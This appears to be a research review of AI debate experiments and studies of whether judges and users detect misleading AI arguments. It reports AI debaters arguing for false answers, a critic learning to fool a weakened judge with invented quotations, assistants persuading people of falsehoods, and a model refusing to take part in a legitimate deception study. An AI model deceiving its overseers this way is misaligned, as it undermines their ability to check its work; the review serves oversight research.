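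| Debaters and consultants | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With human debaters, judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing only 3.5% of the story on average. The practical maximum was about 92.5%, because some questions were faulty or ambiguous. With GPT-4 arguing instead, debate showed no advantage over consultancy, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

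The stronger AI debaters in the later experiment restored debate's advantage. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. However, the AI judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy exaggerates the contrast. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) pointed out that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right exactly half the time.

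Much of the judges' success seems to have come from the quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges did best with only quotations, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with only arguments. A judge can trust a verified quotation without knowing anything about the subject. Without verified quotations, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. The same tool could help the bookkeeper if software confirmed that a sentence came from the trial report. She could use it to check that the trial had no control group, but not to judge whether that mattered.

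### Practice at judging

Both groups of researchers trained their judges in judging but not in science fiction. In the 2023 experiment, judges learned the correct answer after every debate, and the participants met regularly to discuss cases that had gone wrong. Some of the advice from these meetings would suit any subject, such as asking a consultant for the lines around a quotation, or describing the best case for the other answer and seeing whether the consultant can disprove it.

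Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Judges did have room to improve. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and a third of the mistaken verdicts in debates came from judges who stopped too soon, either after one round or just after changing their minds. Judges can learn to wait for a reply without learning anything about the subject.

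Khan and colleagues stopped giving judges feedback after the initial training because they wanted to limit learning. They had also kept only 21 of their 30 recruits, based on how well they explained their verdicts and agreed with each other. Over a series of experiments with different questions and debaters, the judges' accuracy in debates where they couldn't ask questions stayed between 86% and 92%. Practice alone therefore probably didn't have a large effect, though changes in question difficulty could have hidden a small one.

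The evidence from AI judges is more direct but mixed. Khan's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 human debates. Its accuracy rose when it was trained to predict the correct answer and fell when it was trained to imitate human judges' reasoning. Showing GPT-4 Turbo a few solved debates raised its accuracy by up to six percentage points. But those debates were all about the same kind of story, and a later test on nine tasks found no significant benefit from showing judges six examples.

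### Lacking a text and lacking a skill

In these experiments the judge had an access gap, because it couldn't read the story. An AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so the missing text explained most of the first judge's difficulty. A judge with a skill gap has all the information and still can't tell which answer is right. The bookkeeper mostly has a skill gap, because she could read every page of a trial report without seeing why the patients might have improved without the treatment.

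Debaters can close an access gap by giving the judge the right facts, but to close a skill gap they have to make the reasoning simple enough for the judge to follow. Domain training is meant for skill gaps. Even an expert on science fiction would have to guess what happens in a story she hasn't read, so the results with hidden stories provide little evidence about domain training.

Debate has been much less successful when the judge is less skilled than the debaters. Khan and colleagues tried GPT-4 debaters with Claude 2, a weaker model, as judge, on tests such as a general-knowledge exam. The judge did no better than when it answered alone. The researchers suspected that the judge could not reason well enough about the arguments. On graduate-level science questions, the GPT-4 debaters themselves did not know enough to make a persuasive case.

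### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University tried to test a skill gap with human judges. They hired five people with no programming experience, all of whom had worked on Khan's experiments. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the output the program would produce. AI systems argued for one or both of the outputs. Judges could search the web, but on average they visited fewer than one website per question.

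The researchers gave up after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions, they could not get the models to argue competently for the wrong output. On harder ones, the models made too many mistakes on both sides. In the second pilot, they also had to remove any hint of deception from the instructions because Claude 3 Opus would otherwise refuse to take part.

Judges did well in consultancy, which made the test invalid, because an experiment on whether debate protects non-experts needs a consultant who can fool them. The researchers therefore did not treat the result as evidence against debate, and with so few sessions it could not have been strong evidence either way. The same design might work with today's much stronger models if researchers could get them to argue for falsehoods.

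### AI judges on nine tasks

Researchers can study skill gaps on a much larger scale by using AI judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, ranging from the small Gemma-7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers hid an article from the judge in three of the nine tasks and hid nothing in the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images.

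Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except Gemma-7B. On text tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. Gemma-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with a debate than without one.

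The researchers also let the AI system choose which answer to defend, as it more likely would in real use. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to be persuaded when the system had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In debate, they were much better at rejecting its wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting its right ones. Judges in debate may have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, less willing to accept the system's answer in general, or both.

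An analysis of the strongest judge's mistakes suggests that some came from poor reasoning rather than a lack of subject knowledge. One task gave the judge every rule it needed to solve logic puzzles, such as working out from a list of statements about cats whether a cat called Fae is a herbivore. In 11 of the 12 mistakes that Kenton and colleagues examined, the judge itself reasoned badly, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

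Knowing more facts would not have prevented those errors. On a second task, about common misconceptions, half of the 12 mistakes were on ambiguous questions, and one was impossible to avoid without outside information. A course on the subject might help with a few of these cases, but practice in reasoning or access to a reference source seems more relevant to most of them.

### Judges that check and judges that summarise

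*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on skill gaps. AI judges received programming problems and visual logic puzzles, each with an answer from a stronger model. In consultancy, that model defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, which makes consultancy a fairer baseline than in the earlier experiments.

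The table gives gains in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers. The last two columns cover a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and show how often the judges worked something out for themselves.

| Judge | Task | Problems it solved alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
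| Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | code | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | code | 59.0% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | code | 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the improvement that matters most if their verdicts are used to train a model.

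Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone, and the judge verified the critic's objection instead of summarising it as testimony. In all five cases, the model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but gained as much from debate as almost any other judge. A judge can therefore benefit from debate on problems far beyond its own ability. By contrast, gpt-oss-20B failed even though it evidently knew how to check code. It usually checked the code when there was no critic but mostly stopped when there was one.

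There are only five pairs of models, and the same two failed both conditions. It is therefore unclear whether checking would help a judge whose critic is no better than the judge, or whether a very good critic could help a judge that doesn't check. The models that benefited were also the most capable, so a general threshold of ability, like the one Irving and Askell conjectured, might also explain the pattern. The puzzles were harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to compare judges across the two tasks.

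The range for Qwen3.5-35B comes from two versions of its instructions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the original version encouraged scepticism. The judge then rejected far more correct answers without catching correspondingly more wrong ones, so the instruction evidently made it more suspicious but no better at checking. The effect was strongest in consultancy, which made debate look better by comparison. A simpler instruction halved debate's gain.

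### The same knowledge with less reasoning

Models of different strength differ in both knowledge and reasoning, so comparing them doesn't show which one matters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), by some of the Google DeepMind researchers who had studied the nine tasks, comes closer to separating the two. The researchers trained a model on competition maths, with a weaker model as judge. In one version, they weakened the judge further by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge still knew as much mathematics, but could no longer work through the problem.

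The weakened judge was much easier to fool. The critic learned to deceive it by inventing quotations from the solution or wrongly accusing its opponent of misreading the question. The critic's valid objections were nearly always about copying mistakes, possibly because these were among the few faults this judge could confirm. If so, teaching judges to check for more kinds of mistake could also give debaters a reason to make more kinds of valid objection.

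Letting the first debater reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. With the reply, the model learned almost as much mathematics as it did with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply did not help when the judge could reason normally. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that further rounds made no difference to their judges' verdicts, although they did not train the debaters.

In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the ordinary judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones in a separate test. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too erratic, and either problem would limit how much a knowledgeable critic could help.

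### What the experiments varied

| Experiment | Judges | What the judges lacked | What differed between judges or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | people | time to read the story | help from debaters |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | people | the story | type of help |
| Khan and colleagues | people and AI | the story | type of help; for AI, also access and model |
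| New York University pilots | people | programming skill | type of help |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI | an article, ability, or both | access and model |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI | ability | model |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | AI | ability | room to reason |

None of these experiments compared judges who were given a lesson in the subject with judges who were not. Comparisons between stronger and weaker AI models come closest, but those models differ in more than subject knowledge. The experiments with human judges varied the help that judges received but not their knowledge of the subject. Any conclusion about domain training therefore depends on what judges had to do in particular cases.

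### The least a judge must know

One of the programming problems shows how little a check can require. The program received a number of points, n, and a target, s. It had to arrange the points as a tree, with one point at the top and the others branching down from it, so that the sizes of all the points added up to s. A point's size is the number of points in the part of the tree that starts there, including itself. If no such tree existed, the program had to report that the target was impossible.

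The proposed program ruled out only targets smaller than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the problem's examples, produced a convincing table of checks and accepted the program. With a critic, it learned that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, and that the program would fail on three points and a target of 3. The judge worked through this case and correctly rejected the program.

The bookkeeper could do the same on paper. Three points can form only two kinds of tree. If two points hang directly from the top one, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. If the points form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 6. A total of 3 is therefore impossible, but the program does not rule it out, because 3 is not smaller than 3.

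To reach this verdict, she would have to understand what "size" means in the problem, follow one line of the program and know that a single failure makes the whole program wrong. She would not have to write a correct program, find the faulty line herself or prove the general formula.

She would still have to do the check. Elasky and colleagues describe another case in which the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and then rejected the objection with high confidence. Rereading the program would have been enough to avoid this mistake.

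A check of this kind also depends on the critic finding the faulty step. In physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano encountered arguments with so many parts that neither debater could say with confidence where the mistake was, even though both knew the conclusion was false. A judge who can check any single step then has no way to choose which one to check. Such arguments were not a significant problem in the debates about stories.

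A judge may need more expertise to know what follows from a failed check than to carry out the check. One wrong output is enough to reject a program in a programming contest, but the case of the infection drug shows that a missing control group isn't enough to reject a medical claim. The bookkeeper would therefore also have to know what a control group is for.

Mathematics has a similar complication, because a solution can contain a bad step and still end with the right number. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a bad step may then have to solve the problem independently. In pilot debates on olympiad problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. Overseers would need to know less if developers asked them only whether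 a particular step was valid and tested the correctness of the whole answer another way.

These cases suggest that a short course for debate judges should spend less time on general facts about the subject. It could teach judges to carry out the most common checks, to recognize when a failed check is decisive, and to do the check before believing either side. Researchers could test this by teaching one group the facts of a subject and another group its checks, then showing both groups the same debates. Some objections in the debates should be true but irrelevant, like the one about the infection drug.

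## Do experience and confidence protect debate judges from misleading argument?

Liu and colleagues recorded judges' experience and confidence in their October 2026 study of persuasive tactics, and neither seems to have protected the judges from misleading arguments. Either might have helped a judge who had taken no course in the subject, because she may still have weighed many arguments before and may at least feel unsure when one is misleading her.

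### The detective debates

Each of the 369 judges read one debate between two AI systems about a detective story. One system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story and had to decide which accusation was right. Both systems had to keep to the story's facts, but in most debates one of them slanted its case to exploit a common bias. The slant favoured the true accusation in half of these debates and the false one in the rest, so the researchers could measure its effect separately from the effect of arguing for the truth.

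The system that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when its own case was slanted and 50% when its opponent's was. The average shift towards the slanted side was half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 71% of verdicts when neither case was slanted, so slanting its case brought no visible gain, and the shift seems to have come from slanting the second speaker's case. This pattern is uncertain because only 72 people judged unslanted debates.

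Judges were right a little over 51% of the time, barely better than chance, whether or not a debate was slanted. The slant helped the correct side as often as it hurt it, so average accuracy did not fall. The study included no debates in which both sides were slanted, as might happen if two AI systems both learned in training that slanted arguments win.

The task was difficult partly because the researchers used, as the false answer, the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another.

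Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage for the first speaker, but each story had a fixed speaking order. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

### Experienced judges did no better

Judges rated their experience judging debates, their experience taking part in them, their familiarity with detective stories and puzzles, and their familiarity with the kind of slant in their debate. None of the four ratings was associated with higher accuracy.

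People who knew detective puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least. This difference is only just statistically significant (p = .048). The researchers tested four ratings against two outcomes, and eight such tests have roughly a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that reading detective stories makes people worse judges.

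Judges' familiarity with the kind of slant made no difference to their estimated odds of siding with it. But the estimate is imprecise. It is also consistent with the odds falling by 13% for each point on the seven-point familiarity scale, which would mean a fall of more than half between the least and the most familiar judges. The study therefore found no sign that familiarity protects judges, but it could have missed a useful amount of protection.

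Judges with moderate judging experience seemed to follow the slant more often than those with little or a lot, but the evidence is weak (p = .077). This pattern would fit the surge of confidence that Sanchez and Dunning found among beginners.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of domain training. Judges may have overrated their experience, and the researchers did not assign it at random. Detective stories also don't draw on a body of specialist knowledge as drug trials do, so a regular reader has few facts or methods that another judge lacks. Judges may also have limited their effort, since a correct verdict added only 50 cents to their $4.50 fee.

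### Noticing the slant

After the verdict, the researchers asked judges whether they had noticed any biased behaviour and which side had shown more of it. In the slanted debates, 88 of the 297 judges said the correct side had shown more. Those judges had chosen the correct side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014).

Warnings about manipulation are meant to produce this kind of resistance, but here it did not improve the verdicts. The judges who spotted the slanted side were right 52% of the time and the others 51%. Because the slant favoured the true side in half the debates, a judge who marked down a slanted case rejected the truth about as often as a falsehood. Marking down slanted cases would help if misleading debaters used slant more than honest ones, but both have a reason to use it when they are rewarded for winning.

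It is also doubtful that noticing the slant caused the resistance. Judges may have called one side's case the more biased because they had already rejected it, which would produce the same figures. Judges were also poor at detecting slant. They reported bias in 55% of slanted debates and 49% of unslanted ones (d′ = 0.17), so some of the 88 had probably guessed. Warning a random half of the judges before they read the debate would show whether looking for slant changes verdicts.

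### Two findings about confidence

The 107 judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. In the slanted debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds that a judge sided with the slant, although the 95% interval ranges from no increase to a 42% increase.

Carro and colleagues found that confident verdicts were more reliable. Of the 507 participants in their five experiments, 92 each judged a debate alone, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen of them changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four changed from right to wrong. One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned their flights, and the false one was that it funded early research and then gave up.

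To study confidence, Carro and colleagues pooled these judges' verdicts with those that other judges gave after a debate but before discussing it in a group. Overall, 61% of the verdicts were right. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, which implies about 56% for the rest.

| | Liu and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | four detective stories | 100 questions about ten technologies |
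| Could judges know the answer beforehand? | no | sometimes |
| Deliberate slant | on one side of most debates | none |
| All verdicts correct | 51% | 61% |
| Size of the most confident group | 29% of judges | 28% of verdicts |
| Correct verdicts in that group | under 50% | 75% |

The two confident groups are similar in relative size, and their accuracies differ too much for chance to be a likely explanation.

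The slant does not seem to have made more judges confident, since 29% were highly confident in both slanted and unslanted debates. But it may have changed which side the confident judges chose.

A more promising explanation is that the judges differed in what they could check for themselves. A judge who remembers Concorde has good reason to feel sure that a debater is wrong to say supersonic airliners never worked. The detective judges had only the debaters' accounts, so their confidence could reflect little except how convincing those accounts seemed. If this explanation is right, domain training could make judges' confidence more informative by giving them independent knowledge to check arguments against.

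Confidence may also reflect how widely people hold an opinion, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose most judges choose the right suspect in one story and the wrong one in another, and 80% of the confident judges side with the majority each time. Confident judges would then be right 80% of the time on the first story and 20% on the second, or 50% overall. When most people are right on most questions, as after Carro's debates, the same tendency makes confidence look like a sign of accuracy. With only four stories, one that misled nearly everyone could reverse the result. Liu and colleagues have released their judges' responses, so other researchers could test this by analyzing each story separately.

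Reading more can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In Carro's consultancy experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people became more confident after an AI system explained its answers, but were no more accurate than when they saw the answers alone. In *Confirmation bias*, people who researched an AI system's answers online grew more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

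Giving confident verdicts more weight in training would therefore have helped on Carro's questions and probably hurt on the detective stories. Developers would need to test whether confident verdicts are more often correct on questions that resemble the real ones, including some that most judges get wrong.

### What judges already believed

People often come to a debate with views on its subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges with opposing views on COVID-19. From 650 people they selected 34 who held mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered once, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant,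 and then answered again. They could question the AI systems, which cited both reliable and unreliable sources.

| Judges' views | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate benefited mainstream judges most, but they measure that benefit against consultancy. Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate itself. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the lead could be due to chance.

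In their breakdown of the consultancy sessions, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 86% of sessions when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 53% for sceptics. The sceptics were harder to convince and possibly more discerning, with a d′ of 0.83 against 0.52 for mainstream judges. The difference in discernment may be due to chance, but there is no sign that holding the accepted view of a subject protected judges from a misleading consultant.

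However, a judge's general outlook revealed little about whether she knew a particular fact, since mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time before any help and sceptics about 61%. Human knowledge can be valuable when an AI system lacks it. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with an AI system did better than either alone, and concluded that such knowledge had probably contributed. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

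Debate's lead over consultancy could also be partly due to selection and practice. The researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the original 68 for their thoughtful engagement in the consultancy sessions, so the debate judges were a selected group with more experience. The seven-point gains are more reliable evidence, because they come from comparing the same judges' answers before and after each debate.

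In Carro's experiment, judges' general beliefs mattered more, because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit a false general belief. Someone who thought that no supersonic aircraft had ever worked would have reason to doubt that the government had banned their flights. Before the debate, 62% of judges with a true general belief chose the right statement, compared with 20% of those with a false one. Afterwards the figures were 70% and 44%.

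Judges with a false general belief gained more mainly because more of them had started with the wrong answer. About a third of the judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in each group: 6 of 18 with a true general belief and 13 of 36 with a false one. A true belief gave judges a better starting point but no visible advantage in learning from the debate, though a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed with numbers this small. Judges with false beliefs finished slightly more confident than the others (70 against 66 out of 100), even though they were right much less often.

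Confidence before the debate may even make a judge harder to correct. Among Rahman's judges who started with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence but only 33% of those with high confidence. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it at similar rates, about 13% with high confidence and 12% with low. The groups are small, and Rahman and colleagues do not report a test of these differences. But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also found that people who were surer of their first answer were less willing to adopt a conflicting one from an AI system. A course that raises confidence more than accuracy could therefore make judges less likely to correct their mistakes, without protecting them from misleading arguments.

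Debate improved the calibration of Rahman's judges, which was poor after consultancy. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. A judge who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.250. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

### No randomised trial of judge training

Searches of recent preprints and the wider web found no trial that randomly assigned debate judges to domain training. The searches did not cover medical databases or news reports, so such a trial may exist. AISI's list of open questions about human judges includes whether they should discuss their verdicts, take more time or question the AI system, but not whether they should be trained in the subject.

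Liu and colleagues gave all their judges a practice debate with feedback, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. Carro and colleagues came slightly closer to such a comparison. In their experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology, so the debate could serve as a very short lesson in the subject. Before the debate, 51% answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58% answered the second correctly. The result was not reliably better than chance, and no comparison group answered the second question without reading a debate. The participants also saw no arguments about the second question, so the experiment tested what they had learned about the technology, not how well they could judge a debate about it.

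Liu's 68 debates are public, so another team could show them to judges randomly assigned to receive a lesson or no lesson. If each judge gave one verdict, the trial would need about 500 trained and 500 untrained judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a lesson that removed the whole 8.6-point shift, and about 2,000 in each group for a lesson that halved it. The trial would also need more than four stories, and arguments from a persuader that had practised on people who had taken the lesson.

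## Do experts and trained users catch more errors by AI assistants?

Outside experiments, most overseers read the output of a single assistant and decide whether to use it, rather than watching two AI systems argue. Their position is like that of the judge in consultancy, except that nobody has told the assistant which side to take. If an assistant tells the bookkeeper that the migraine tablet works, she has to notice the missing control group herself, because there is no second system to point it out.

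People in the bookkeeper's position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to evidence against it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. The bookkeeper would make a commission error if she noticed that the trial had no control group but accepted the assistant's conclusion anyway, and an omission error if she overlooked a dangerous side effect because the assistant hadn't mentioned it.

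General distrust is a poor remedy when the assistant is usually right. Suppose it answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. An overseer who catches half of its mistakes corrects five answers, but if she also overrules one correct answer in ten, she introduces nine new errors. The final answers are then 86% correct, compared with 90% if she had accepted them all. *Confirmation bias* reports a similar result from an early experiment, in which people who discussed difficult questions with a language model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time.

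### Courses in using AI

In the most relevant medical trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. A random half of the doctors got unaltered suggestions, while the rest got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

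Doctors shown unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those shown flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors shown unaltered suggestions ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those shown flawed ones. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the doctors shown flawed suggestions got only about 62% of the flawed cases right.

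These doctors were therefore still vulnerable to flawed advice after twenty hours of training, but the training may have helped them. All 44 had taken the course, so we don't know how untrained doctors would have done with the same advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* doesn't show this either, because all 60 doctors in that trial had also been trained.

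In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial meant to improve how people judge their own competence and use AI advice. People who overrated themselves had been relying on the AI system too little, and the tutorial helped them rely on it more appropriately. However, it risked making people who underrated themselves use the advice less well, so the same training can apparently help some overseers and harm others.

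Knowing more about AI may also make people overconfident. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues mentioned earlier, people with AI help overestimated their scores. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers measured this knowledge and did not teach it, so the result can't show that a course in AI literacy causes overconfidence. It does suggest that such a course should test how accurately students judge their own performance, as well as what they know.

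### Learning to distrust a bad assistant

An overseer can't learn from a general course how far to trust a particular assistant, but she might learn it from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and participants got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first four conversations, the adviser built up a record of being always right, always wrong, or right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted its answer in that last conversation.

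| Experiment | Adviser | Did people learn the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | another person | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the last conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about. With feedback, people became warier of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, though it still persuaded them 61% of the time. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference.

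The first two experiments took place at different times, so the third randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. It also gave the assistant a harder task, arguing against the correct answer that each participant had been most confident about. Feedback again made the difference. People who never learned the right answers gave up a correct belief 48% of the time after talking to an assistant that had been wrong throughout and 38% of the time after talking to one that had been right throughout, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

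Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line recommendation instead of having a conversation with the assistant. The recommendation changed their minds 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations, so the assistant's arguments accounted for much of the effect.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A good record helped GPT-5 but had no clear effect for the human advisers, perhaps because they often couldn't explain even a correct answer convincingly. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI systems tends to start high and fall with evidence of mistakes.

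### What feedback taught them

Feedback could also make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, an assistant that had been right four times gave wrong advice the fifth time. It talked 67% of participants out of a correct answer if they had received feedback confirming its earlier advice, but only 38% if they had not. The same effect would help an AI system mislead overseers if it gave sound advice on questions they could check and misleading advice on the rest.

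Participants seem to have learned how far to trust the assistant, but not how to tell its sound arguments from its misleading ones. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the assistant was about as persuasive when arguing for a false answer (82%) as for a true one (76%). In effect, feedback changed how readily participants accepted what that assistant said, which is useful if the assistant is consistently good or bad, but much less so if it makes occasional errors.

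People often failed to act on problems they had noticed. In the first experiment, participants followed the consistently wrong assistant's advice 61% of the time, but afterwards rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. In the second, people without feedback recognised that the reliable assistant had made fewer mistakes than the others, but relied on all the assistants equally.

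Participants also couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong. The researchers had told it to argue for false claims, but participants rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely explanations. An overseer who mistakes deception for honest error may correct that one answer and keep trusting the system.

The instructions warned participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically about its advice, but that general warning did not prevent any of this.

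These results probably exaggerate how easily a motivated professional would give in to the assistant. The participants in the first three experiments were students, nobody earned more for being right, and the researchers had instructed the assistant to persuade. However, the feedback was better than most overseers can expect, because it was immediate, unambiguous and always correct.

### Knowledge, confidence and effort

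Jones and colleagues also had students rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and slightly more accurate on the original questions, but no harder to persuade. In probability they were, if anything, easier to persuade.

This is weak evidence against domain training. The ratings were self-reported, only 3% were at the advanced level, and the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. Expertise barely helped students answer the questions, so there was little reason to expect it to help them defend their answers against GPT-4.5.

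Students with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the assistant's success. That is small compared with the effect of feedback, which in the third experiment produced a 46-point gap between the reliable and the unreliable assistant. Because the result is a correlation, it does not show that a course could produce the same resistance by encouraging people to think harder.

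Confidence did make people somewhat harder for an AI adviser to persuade, but mainly when they started with the right answer. The researchers pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments and used a model to estimate how often the adviser succeeded. Among people who started with the right answer, the estimate fell from 82% for those who were 50% confident to 60% for those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. As with Carro's debate judges, confidence probably helped when it came from knowledge that people could check the arguments against. But it was a poor sign of such knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

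### Technical skill and knowing the answer

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people using AI assistants that an attacker had compromised, and found that technical professionals were no better than other people at noticing something wrong. With only a standard warning at the start, the professionals noticed 6.8% of the time and the others 9.6%. On one programming task, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others.

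Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but the overall gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Every task also contained an attack, so someone who suspected everything would have scored perfectly. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave no visible protection and that nearly everyone missed the problem.

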